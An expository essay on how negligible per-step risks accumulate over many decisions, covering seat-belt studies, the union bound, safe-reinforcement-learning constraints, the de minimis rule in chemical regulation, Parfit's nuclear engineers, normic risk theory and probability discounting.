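# Rare threats over many decisions: when negligible risks accumulate and how the total can be bounded

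## How small risks add up over many decisions

When a person or a machine faces the same small danger many times, the chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of exposures. This applies to drivers, chemical regulators, satellite operators, robots and software agents that take thousands of actions a day. Theorists describe these situations as sequences of decisions. Each decision is a step, the whole sequence is a run, and the horizon is the number of steps over which somebody judges the run. A failure is the event that everyone wants to keep rare, such as a death, a collision or a lost satellite. The total risk is the probability of at least one failure during the run.

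Nobody can attend to every remote danger, so people and institutions often use a per-step threshold, a probability below which they ignore a threat in a single decision. Regulators use a version called the de minimis rule. A threshold that is sensible for one decision can be reckless when applied to a million. How much risk accumulates under a given threshold depends mostly on the number of steps and on whether failures at different steps have a common cause.

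### One trip or forty thousand

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, attributed this partly to drivers considering the risk one trip at a time. They estimated that about one person trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At those odds, wearing a belt on any single trip hardly seems worth the effort, and each safe arrival seems to confirm this. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

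The psychologists argued that the drivers were not being foolish, because people have limited time and attention. Someone who worried about falling elevators, bursting dams and exploding televisions would get nothing else done, they said, so it makes sense to ignore threats with probabilities near zero. But a safety official is responsible for everyone's trips together. At 163 billion person trips a year, a one in 3.5 million chance of death per trip amounts to more than 46,000 deaths.

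Slovic and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon would change people's minds. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to read the figures for either a single trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of 41 people (10%) expected their belt use to change, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

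These are expected changes in habit, so they don't show what share of either group would have worn a belt. A more serious problem is that, along with the numbers, the single-trip group read that wearing belts was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". The experiment cannot separate the effect of the horizon from that of the advice. Also, "disabling" only meant disabling beyond the day of the accident, which is a low threshold for a statement that went on to use the phrase "serious injury".

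A larger follow-up looked at behaviour as well as attitudes. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, divided 285 people among eight groups. Some saw or heard messages about the lifetime risk, and others got an ordinary seat belt film, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. Of those who received both the television and the radio version of the lifetime message, 31% later reported wearing belts more often, against 6% of those who received no message. The two radio versions on their own managed 11% and 14%, no better than the drunk-driving film. Observed belt use did go up sharply during the study, but the researchers could not credit the rise to any particular message. So the lifetime figure seems to move what people say, and the evidence that it moves what they do is thin. (Belt use has since gone from roughly 11% of drivers in 1979 to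 91.3% of adults in front seats in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a survey by the US road safety agency. Nothing in these experiments would explain a change of that size.)

Experience does little to correct people's neglect of small risks. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), people who learned the odds of a gamble by sampling its outcomes chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, and 78% of them had seen the rare event less often than its probability implied. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of 13.3 percentage points between choices from experience and choices from a written description for events with a probability of 5% or less.

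### The arithmetic

The basic quantity is the hazard: the probability of failure at a step, given that none has happened before it. Write h_t for the hazard at step t. A run gets through n steps without failure with probability

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n),

and the total risk is one minus that product. This much is exact for any run. If failures at different steps are independent and equally likely, every hazard equals the same number p, and the total risk is

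1 − (1 − p)^n.

Slovic and colleagues used this formula for their lifetime figures and stated in a footnote that it assumes independence. For a hazard of one in a million, the formula gives the following:

| Steps (n) | Total risk | n × p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |

If each of n steps carries the same small, independent risk p of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−np). This is close to np while np is small, but grows more slowly after that. At a risk of one in a million per step, it reaches one half after about 693,000 steps. A million steps produce one failure on average, but some runs have several failures and about 37% have none.

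The formula can also be used to find the hazard allowed at each step for a given total risk. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a million steps requires a hazard of about one in 100 million per step, a hundred times lower than the one-in-a-million figure that looked negligible. No fixed positive threshold is strict enough for every horizon, because failure becomes likely over enough steps if the agent ignores a hazard of that size at each one.

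Ignoring risks below a cut-off can make a choice depend on how the decision is divided up, as the online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* illustrates with a car journey. Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a single mile carries about two in a billion. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below one in 100 million. If the driver treats the journey as one decision, the risk is above the cut-off and the driver wears a seat belt. If the driver decides afresh at each mile, the risk is below the cut-off every time and the belt stays off for the whole journey, although the danger is the same. A driver who weighed the inconvenience of the belt against its expected benefit would avoid this problem, because both add up over the 500 miles, whereas the cut-off is the same for one mile as for 500. The essay recommends judging the total risk and adopting a policy based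 on it, which here means always wearing the belt.

### A bound that needs no independence

Real failures are seldom independent, and often nobody knows how they depend on one another. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, copes with this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_n) ≤ P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_n).

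The probability that at least one event occurs cannot exceed the expected number of events, because whenever any event occurs, the number of events is at least one. The last column of the table above gives this bound. When the expected number is small, the bound is only slightly higher than the probability from the exact formula.

Adding up the risks of the individual decisions sometimes gives the exact total, not just an upper bound. If exactly one of a million boxes holds a bomb, each box has a one-in-a-million chance of holding it before any are opened, and an agent that opens them all is certain to find it. The total risk is 100%, which equals the bound, while the formula for independent steps would have given 63%.

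The union bound is common in the mathematics of safe machine learning. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot and a small drone by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error toward a reward. Their method adjusts the robot's behaviour K times, using estimates from a batch of trial runs each time. If the estimates from each batch are misleading with probability at most δ, then by the union bound the behaviour stays within a stated margin of its safety limit throughout training with probability at least 1 − Kδ. If δ is one in 10,000, this guaranteed probability is 90% for 1,000 adjustments and zero for 10,000.

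The risk of statistical error is easier to reduce than most physical hazards, few of which can be cut tenfold with only a fifth more effort. The number of trial runs the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making δ ten times smaller takes at most about 22% more runs.

### Running for ever

If an agent will take a fixed number of steps n, it can divide a permitted total risk d (engineers call it a failure budget) equally and allow each step d/n. If the number of steps is unlimited, equal allowances don't work, because any constant positive allowance eventually adds up to more than d. The total risk can stay below a limit forever only if the allowances have a finite sum.

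If the risks allowed at each step sum to d, the union bound keeps the total risk at or below d, however long the run lasts. Conversely, if the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. The chance of surviving a step with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h), so the probability of surviving every step is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. This can happen even when the hazards shrink. An agent whose hazard at step t is d/t still fails eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

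Dividing by the square of t does work. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so an agent can allow step t

6d / (π²t²)

and the allowances add up to exactly d. Take d = 1%. The first step gets 0.61%, the tenth about 0.006%, and the thousandth about six in a billion. The first ten steps use up 94% of the budget between them. Other schedules would do as well, for instance d/2^t, which is even more lopsided.

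Such a schedule is hard to follow because the agent has to keep getting safer indefinitely. If its risk per step has a minimum it can't reduce, for example because a component fails once in a billion steps whatever the agent does, the allowance eventually falls below that minimum. The agent can then stay within the budget only by taking a riskless option, such as shutting down, if it has one.

### When every step depends on the same hidden fact

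A footbridge illustrates the main exception to this pattern. Suppose a walker crosses the same footbridge every day, and there is one chance in a thousand that the builders used defective steel. If they did, each crossing has a 10% chance of collapsing the bridge, and if they didn't, the bridge is perfectly safe. The risk of collapse on the first crossing is therefore one in 10,000.

Put that number into the formula for independent steps, with 10,000 crossings, and the total risk comes out at 63%. The true figure is 0.1%. The walker can only come to grief if the steel is bad, and crossing again does not make the steel any worse. In general, if a hidden fact has probability q, and each step carries a hazard r when the fact holds and none when it doesn't, the total risk over n steps is

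q × (1 − (1 − r)^n),

which never exceeds q, however many steps the agent takes. The survival product from earlier still holds. Each safe crossing is some evidence that the steel is sound, so the hazard falls as the run goes on, and the falling hazards have a finite sum.

The exception is easy to misuse because it applies only when every step depends on the same fact. A walker who crosses 10,000 different bridges, each with its own one-in-a-thousand chance of bad steel, still faces a one-in-10,000 risk at every crossing. The total risk is again 63%, because crossing one bridge safely is no evidence about the next.

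Most runs of decisions combine a lasting risk with fresh ones. If a harmful hidden fact holds with probability q, and each of n steps adds a fresh hazard of at most p, the total risk is at most q + np, and np exceeds q when n is large enough. Driving also seems to combine the two, since some of the danger is fresh on each trip (other drivers, ice) and some comes from lasting facts about the driver. The 33% lifetime figure is therefore somewhat too high as an average over people. In the extreme case where half of all drivers face twice the average risk of injury and the other half face none, the average chance of at least one injury is about 28%.

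### What the agent can see

So far the hazards have been plain numbers, but in most problems they depend on where the agent is and what it does there. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a toy example with four squares in a row from west to east. The third square is a goal in the original, but here it is an open stairwell. The agent can move east or west. It goes the way it intended with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and it stays put when a wall blocks it. Falling down the stairwell is an absorbing failure, which means the run cannot recover from it. The textbook section *12.5 Decision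 Processes* defines an absorbing state as one in which no action has any effect.

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation the agent may meet. For an agent that can see which square it is on, a cautious policy is to go west from squares 1 and 2 and east from square 4. The first move is safe if the agent starts on square 1 and carries a 10% chance of a fall if it starts on square 2 or 4. If the agent is equally likely to start on any of the three squares, the average chance of a fall on the first move is just under 7%.

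If the three safe squares now look alike, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent gets only imperfect signals of the state. The agent must act on its belief, which is its probabilities over the possible states given everything it has done and observed. At the start, the belief assigns one third to each safe square, and a policy now has to map beliefs to actions. A move east is very dangerous from square 2 and slightly dangerous from square 4, and its average hazard is one third. A move west is very dangerous from square 4 and slightly dangerous from square 2, so its average hazard is also one third. Being unable to tell the squares apart therefore makes the first move five times as dangerous, although the floor plan and the effects of each move are unchanged.

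A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that finds out it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. This is a reasonable way to learn if the robot can back up and try again, but if the crash is absorbing, the information comes too late to use.

Risk also accumulates when an agent can see where it is. An agent that knows it is on square 4 and keeps pushing east against the wall still slips toward the stairwell one time in ten, and its total risk passes 99% by the 44th step.

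### Limits per step, per run and per hour

A designer who wants to limit failures must decide what the limit applies to. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) found in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use many different formulations but have done little work on how they relate.

Some designers limit the risk at each step, which the survey calls an instantaneous constraint. This limit is easy to state, but it ignores how long the system will run, and the total risk it permits depends on how short the designer makes each step. Suppose a controller may run a one-in-a-million risk at each step. If it acts ten times a second, the limit permits a total risk of about 3.5% in an hour. If it acts a hundred times a second, the same limit permits about 30%.

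A limit per run applies to the total risk. A requirement that the probability of failure stay below a stated number is a chance constraint, and control theorists call it a joint chance constraint when it covers failure at any step of the run. People usually mean this kind of limit when they ask whether something is safe, but it is hard to work with. According to Wachi and colleagues, most researchers do not tackle it directly, and one standard substitute is a limit on the expected number of steps that the agent spends in unsafe states. By the union bound, that number is never smaller than the total risk, so the substitute is conservative.

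The expected number of unsafe steps can greatly overstate the probability that a run has any. For example, one robot bumps into a wall in 1% of its runs, for a single step each time. Another gets stuck against a wall in only 0.1% of its runs, but for 100 steps each time. The second robot is a tenth as likely to have an unsafe run, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is ten times higher. Mestres and colleagues point out that limiting the expected number is not equivalent to limiting the probability, and their method handles the probability directly. The two quantities are equal when failure is absorbing and only entry into it counts, because each run can then contain at most one failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define a policy's risk as the probability of entering an error state, express it as a cumulative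 sum of this kind, and look for good policies whose risk stays below a threshold set by the user.

Many formulations of such sums discount the future by weighting a harm at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below one. With γ at 0.99 and a constant one-in-a-million chance of harm at each step, the discounted sum never exceeds one in 10,000, however long the run, while the actual chance of at least one harm over a million steps is about 63%. A discounted limit makes sense if the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step. If the agent keeps running, the limit does not bound the accumulated risk it was meant to control.

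A limit on the risk per run also doesn't specify what counts as a run. If a run is one flight, an aircraft with a 1% chance of failure on each flight meets a 1% limit, but it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred flights.

The remaining option is to limit risk per unit of time, distance or some other exposure. American road deaths, for example, stood at 3.31 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1976, the lowest rate up to then. Such rates do not change when the steps are divided more finely, and they allow fair comparisons between long and short runs. But limiting the rate does not limit the total. At a constant rate λ, the total risk over a time T is 1 − e^(−λT), which approaches one as T grows, and deaths can rise even while the rate falls if people drive more. A limit of one failure per 10,000 hours permits a 0.04% risk of failure for a prototype that flies for four hours,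 but near-certain failure somewhere in a fleet that logs 100,000 hours.

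## Regulating chemicals one at a time: the de minimis rule

Food, water and air contain traces of so many substances that might cause cancer that a regulator could not investigate them all. Many agencies therefore choose a cut-off, often a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and disregard any risk below it. This is called the de minimis rule, after a Latin legal maxim meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

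*Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) lists such cut-offs in the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to consider stricter emission standards for a carcinogen if the most exposed person faced an added lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same threshold for some food additives, but calculated the risk for a consumer at the 90th percentile of exposure. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, did not regulate a carcinogen if the risk to a worker over a career was substantially below one in a thousand. OSHA could therefore ignore a risk large enough to make the EPA consider stricter standards.

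Similar cut-offs are used outside chemical regulation. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back floods only up to the "100-year flood", the size that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. If the years are independent, a town behind such a levee has a 26% chance of a bigger flood within thirty years.

### What the cut-off saves

An official with unlimited time and brainpower would have no use for the rule, in Adler's view. Such an official would judge a policy by its expected effect on people's welfare. For any outcome O, such as a particular person getting cancer, that expected effect is

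P(O) × W(O) + (1 − P(O)) × W(not O),

where P(O) is the probability of the outcome under the policy, and the two W terms are the expected welfare with and without it. As P(O) shrinks, the outcome matters less and less, but nothing special happens at one in a million or at any other number.

Real officials can't list every outcome, let alone weigh them all, so the case for the rule is that it saves effort. Suppose a rough screening of a chemical takes a week and a full assessment takes a year. If an agency screens 500 chemicals and 450 fall below the cut-off, only the other 50 need a full assessment, and the agency can finish in about 60 years of work instead of 500.

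Saving effort is not enough to justify a de minimis test, because tossing a coin or setting the cut-off at one in ten would save even more. To find out whether a test is worth using, officials would have to know what a full analysis would have recommended, and the only sure way to know that is to do one. Adler concludes that some de minimis tests are probably justified, but that nobody has a good method for telling which.

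This seems too pessimistic about practice. An agency could run the full assessment on a random sample of exempt chemicals and count how often the answer changed. Such a sample would miss another danger on Adler's list, which is that the outcomes officials ignore may each be improbable but together have a considerable probability.

### A thousand exemptions

In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (1986), the public administration scholar Jeryl Mumpower expected the rule to do good, or at least no harm, in most instances. Under some circumstances, though, the actual de minimis level can differ greatly from the nominal one.

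If an agency exempts 20 new chemicals a year, each with a lifetime cancer risk of just under one in a million, it will have exempted 1,000 after fifty years. By the union bound, a person who takes in all 1,000 at the permitted dose has an added cancer risk of up to one in 1,000. The agency never approved a risk of that size, although each exemption looks reasonable on its own. Mumpower therefore wanted regulators to judge the strategy by all the risks that accumulate over time, not by how sensible any single exemption seems.

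The one-in-1,000 figure is an upper bound. If the typical exempt chemical carries a hundredth of the risk that the cut-off allows, the total is one in 100,000, and few people are exposed to every chemical, which lowers their risk further. But an agency that has stopped examining these chemicals doesn't know which total is closer to the actual risk.

A chapter in the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* distinguishes two ways exposures can accumulate. One chemical may reach the same person through water, air and food. This is a modest problem because one or two routes usually dominate, and the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest single exposure. Exposure to many different chemicals is much more troubling. If drinking water contained 300 carcinogens, each with a risk of one in 10 million a year, the combined risk over 70 years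 would be about 0.2%.

Regulators can limit the total risk, for example from everything one factory releases, or set a stricter cut-off for each item where there are many items. According to the National Academies, the FDA takes the second approach. Proposed cut-offs for radiation are typically looser than the FDA's, because there are far fewer sources of radiation than food additives.

Adding up the separate figures is safe only if they hold for people exposed to all the chemicals at once. A laboratory that tests a chemical alone may miss a harm that appears only in combination. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) criticizes American pesticide monitoring for ignoring such combined effects because they were difficult and costly to determine, and complains that none of the 60,000 chemicals then in annual use was fully monitored.

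### Region by region or all at once

The obvious remedy, if the problem is that officials consider too few risks at a time, is to apply the de minimis rule to all risks together. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that this cannot be done and that the rule should be abandoned.

Lundgren and Stefánsson start with the choice of cut-off. The philosopher Martin Peterson had held that the boundary of negligible risk is vague, but that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly below it. In reply, they imagine a world of 10^20 people, where a one-in-a-trillion risk of death to each person means 100 million expected deaths. But a risk of one in 10,000 might look tolerable to a community of 100 people, where it would probably kill nobody. So no probability is negligible in itself, and a sensible cut-off has to depend on how many people bear the risk.

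If the cut-off depends on how many people are exposed, someone has to decide which people to count. Suppose a one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible if it falls on no more than 10,000 people, because the chance of even one death is then only about 1%. Now suppose a chemical would impose this risk on everyone in a country of five million. The national government could not ignore the risk under this rule, but 500 districts of 10,000 people deciding separately could each ignore it, because each would probably see no deaths. The chemical would then be used everywhere, killing five people on average, with a chance of over 99% of killing at least one.

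A near-certain death is not negligible, so the way the districts apply the rule defeats its purpose. Allowing a chemical that kills five people could still be justified if it saves thousands. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish accepting a risk, which a government can do after weighing it against the benefits, from ignoring it without any weighing, as the 500 districts did.

That leaves the national government, but the chemical will also affect people not yet born, and its effects will add to those of chemicals the country has not yet introduced. To judge whether the total is negligible, the regulator would have to forecast all of this, which no regulator can do. Even if it were possible, the work would wipe out the saving that was supposed to justify the rule. And if officials may choose freely between the local and the national view, they can get whichever answer they want.

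The local half of this dilemma is hard to escape, but the global half seems weaker because it requires more precision than a regulator needs. An agency that wants to keep the total risk below one in 10,000, and guesses that it will exempt about 1,000 chemicals, can set the cut-off for each at one in 10 million. If it ends up exempting 2,000, the total doubles, but that is still far from ignoring a sure death. The FDA does roughly this with its stricter criteria. This method doesn't help with chemicals that interact. An agency can also do without a cut-off and weigh each chemical's expected harm against its benefits. As with the driver's seat belt, expected harms add up to the same total however the decision is divided, provided that the chemicals don't change one another's effects.

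### Two kinds of paint

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a separate objection to versions of the rule under which officials ignore small risks completely. Suppose an analyst is ranking paints for a playground purely by their risk to health. Two of the paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that causes cancer in children with a very rare condition. The chance that such a child will use the playground is below the cut-off. Under the rule, the analyst must rank the two paints equally, even though the one without the chemical is plainly better.

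In decision theory terms, the safer paint dominates the other, meaning that it is never worse and in one case is better. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, a reply to a later version of the objection, Smith suggests using the ignored risks to break ties, which would pick the safer paint. But this only helps when the paints are otherwise tied. If the safer paint costs a penny more per tin, the rule picks the carcinogenic one.

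Two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, defended the principle in 2021 as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". In response, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, clarified their argument that problems arise whether officials apply the principle locally or globally. A knowledge threshold would presumably let an official ignore a small risk only when there is good evidence that it really is small. This would be sensible, since many small probabilities are little more than guesses, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the 500 districts. Even if officials knew that the risk was exactly one in a million, there would still be five deaths. The 2020 paper had already argued that the dilemma returns at every level of certainty for which anyone sets a cut-off.

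Perhaps the two sides are partly answering different questions. A rule can be useful to a regulator without belonging in a theory of rational choice. But its usefulness also depends on how many times the regulator applies it.

### Parfit's nuclear engineers

The best-known example of accumulation comes from a debate in moral philosophy about voting. In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981) disputed some writers' claim that a person who wants to do the most good should ignore very small chances and so has no reason to vote. He argued that a one-in-100-million chance of swinging an American presidential election is worth having if the better candidate would benefit 200 million people. He also asked whether a nuclear engineer could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

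In that version, a single small chance matters because the stakes are huge. Three years later, Parfit (1984) added repetition in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignore every chance at or below one in a million. Each of the many components in a reactor might then have a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With many reactors, Parfit wrote, "it would not take many days" before the risk had been run a million times.

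Parfit didn't specify the number of components or reactors, so this example assumes 100 reactors with 1,000 components each. That makes 100,000 chances of catastrophe a day, or a million in ten days. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty. A single reactor would have about a 31% chance of a catastrophe in its first year. To keep the total risk for all 100 reactors to 1% over forty years, the engineers would have to reduce each component's daily risk to about seven in a trillion.

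A flaw shared by many components could bunch the failures together, but the expected number in ten days would still be one.

Parfit allowed that when only one life is at stake, worrying about odds of one in a million may be irrational. But small chances stop being negligible when very many people are at stake or when somebody will take the chance very many times, because the large number roughly cancels the small one. The engineers' mistake is to apply the cut-off to one component on one day when they are building a fleet that will run for decades.

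At least one target in actual nuclear regulation avoids this mistake. According to Adler, one safety goal of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission amounts to an annual limit of one in 2 million on the chance that an average person living near a plant dies promptly in a reactor accident. This is still a de minimis figure, but it covers the whole plant, so an engineer can't meet it by dividing the plant into smaller parts.

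### Risks that do not add up

Everything so far assumes that risk is a matter of probability. Martin Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, has defended the normic theory of risk, on which the size of a risk depends on how much explanation the event would need if it happened. If a bus that normally takes no more than 20 minutes takes longer, there must be some reason, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If a poker opponent draws a better hand, that is bad luck and needs no special explanation. On this theory, the risk of an event is low if, given the evidence, the event would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation.

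The formal version ranks all the possibilities that fit the evidence from most to least normal. Give the most normal ones rank 0, the next rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of an event is then the lowest rank at which it happens. To find the abnormality of "P or Q", one looks for the most normal possibility in which either of them happens, so

abnormality of (P or Q) = the smaller of the two abnormalities.

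If P and Q are both very abnormal, then so is "P or Q". The same holds for three events or a million, as long as each is just as abnormal. Smith and others call this pattern of inference checklist reasoning. For example, a motorist checks the fuel, the oil and the tyres before a long drive, finds each in order, and concludes that the risk of anything going wrong is low. This inference can fail when risk is measured by probability, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one.

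Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, used this feature to rescue the de minimis rule from a problem. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, retell an example that shows the problem. A house may contain either of two types of asbestos, but not both. Each type has a probability of one in 20,000, which is below the cut-off of one in 15,000. But the chance of asbestos of some type is one in 10,000, which is above the cut-off. Under the rule, the owner may ignore each type but must not ignore asbestos. These instructions are impossible to follow, because taking precautions against asbestos requires taking precautions against at least one of the types.

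If the cut-off applies to abnormality, the contradiction disappears. When both types of asbestos are abnormal enough to ignore, so is asbestos in general, and it no longer matters how the owner divides up the possibilities. Smith still weighs the remaining outcomes by their probabilities, and allows people to consider the abnormal ones if they wish.

Consistency alone is a poor reason to change what "risk" means, but the normic theory also has an independent motivation. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, describes an enormous pile of revolvers with a single bullet among them. Somebody picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With a million six-chamber revolvers, the chance of a death is one in 6 million, a little over half the risk of a fatal accident on one American car trip in the 1970s. Yet this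 seems an outrageous thing to do, and adding more revolvers doesn't seem to make it much better. The normic theory can explain why, because it counts the risk to the victim as high however large the pile. The bullet has to be somewhere, and it would need no more explanation in this chamber than in any other.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because there is another explanation for the outrage, which is that pulling the trigger benefits nobody. Adler discusses a similar case, a game of Russian roulette with a bomb that has a one-in-10-million chance of exploding, and notes that one possible reason to condemn it is that actions meant to impose a risk of death have no benefits, while driving to work does. If pulling the trigger saved a busload of children, most people would probably care how many revolvers were in the pile.

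### Do two risks make a bigger one?

Two other philosophers, Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson, object that risks do add up. If one gambler loses when a die lands on 6 and another loses when it lands on 5 or 6, the second is surely at greater risk. The original normic theory puts them at the same risk, because no result of a fair die needs a special explanation. The theory has the same implication for serious dangers, so a motorist who sets out with a nearly empty tank and a leaking tyre would be at no greater risk of trouble than one with only the nearly empty tank.

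In a 2026 paper, Smith accepts the point about the motorist and revises the theory. The original scale stopped at events that would need no explanation if they happened. The new one goes further, to events that would need explaining if they didn't happen. If the gauge is near empty and the car still doesn't run out of fuel on a long drive, there must be an explanation, such as a broken gauge. If the tyre also holds, two things need explaining. So the risk that something will go wrong is now higher than the risk of either mishap alone. Low risks still don't add up, as the de minimis rule requires.

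The change doesn't help the gamblers, because rolling a 6 and rolling a 5 or 6 both sit at the midpoint of the new scale. Smith accepts this. He argues that probabilities obviously add up, and that probability is one legitimate way to think about risk, but that insisting every kind of risk must add up comes close to assuming the normic theory is false. Also, if risks add up, they also divide. The risk from the revolver would then shrink toward nothing as the pile grew, which would weaken the case for looking beyond probability.

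That is a fair defence of normic risk as one notion among several, but it is less help to a gambler choosing between the two bets, who would be foolish to treat them alike. Smith's decision theory avoids this mistake because it uses probabilities to weigh the outcomes that remain after people leave out those they are allowed to ignore. Only the omitted outcomes can cause a problem.

### The reactor again

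Whether the normic theory lets Parfit's engineers ignore their components depends on what they know. An exchange about radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off, illustrates this. Lundgren and Stefánsson objected that extreme levels of radon are abnormal, so the theory would let builders ignore the levels that do the most harm. Smith replied that statistics alone don't make an event abnormal. A high reading needs no special explanation if builders know only that radon levels are low on average, but it does need one if they have tested the materials thoroughly and found nothing.

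Suppose the engineers know only that the failure rate is one in a million a day. A failure would then need no special explanation, just as a losing number coming up in a lottery needs none. Under the theory, the engineers therefore must not ignore the risk, as Parfit also concludes. But the theory's reason has nothing to do with accumulation, because it would equally forbid them to ignore the risk from a single component on a single day, even if the failure rate were one in a trillion.

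Now suppose the engineers have inspected every component and every reading is normal. Any failure would need explaining, perhaps by a faulty gauge or a crack that the inspector missed. If that makes each failure abnormal enough to ignore, then by checklist reasoning the engineers may also ignore the possibility that at least one of the 100,000 components will fail in the next month. The probability of that could still be 95%, because inspections can miss one component in a million. The theory permits the engineers to ignore this danger, which is a problem even though it doesn't require them to.

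A defender could set a stricter threshold of abnormality for large fleets, since Smith's theory doesn't fix the threshold in advance. But the threshold would then depend on the number of components, so the engineers would again have to decide how much to count together, which is the question that caused the trouble for probabilities. Lundgren and Stefánsson similarly object that a threshold doesn't guide people's decisions if they may move it whenever it gives a bad answer.

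The chemical regulator would also have difficulty relying on the theory. A one-in-a-million cancer risk is normally estimated from data on doses and exposures, so it is more like the average radon level than the thorough test. On Smith's account, such an estimate does not by itself make a cancer abnormal, however small the risk. The regulator would need some further reason to think that a cancer from this chemical would be hard to explain.

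## Repeated threats to an agent that ignores improbable outcomes

The de minimis rule lets officials ignore small risks because examining them all would take too long. Some philosophers go further and defend probability discounting, which lets an agent treat a small enough probability as zero however much is at stake. This protects the agent from people who make absurd promises or threats, but it can fail badly when the agent faces improbable dangers repeatedly.

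### Pascal's mugging

In a story Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. The story draws on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines how a rational person might answer the stranger.

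According to standard decision theory, Pascal should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Pascal is nearly sure that the stranger is lying. But if he allows even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the offer is genuine, his ten livres buy a thousand happy days on average. If he is more sceptical than that, the stranger can promise more days. Pascal can refuse only if his trust falls as fast as the promises grow, or if there is a limit to how much he values happy days. The stranger can also use the same method with a threat instead of a promise.

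Paying seems absurd. A probability discounter can refuse by treating the chance of magic as zero, so that no promise, however large, affects the decision.

### Where to put the cut-off

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested neglecting very small probabilities in a letter of 1714, to solve a puzzle called the St Petersburg game. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, though few people would pay much to play. If the player neglects very long runs of tails, the expected prize is modest.

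Kosonen collects the thresholds that later writers proposed for ignoring small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, which reasonable people ignored. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for discounting very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes, and has suggested a cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably differ. N. J. J. Smith (not Martin Smith, who defends the normic theory) holds that people may discount small probabilities but don't have to.

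The table below shows two consequences of each cut-off. The last column gives the number of steps after which at least one threat has more likely than not come true, assuming that at every step the agent ignores an independent threat whose probability is just below the cut-off.

| | Cut-off | Value of the St Petersburg game | Steps to a 50% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | about $13 | 6,900 |
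| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about $17 | 100,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | about $50 | 1.4 quadrillion |

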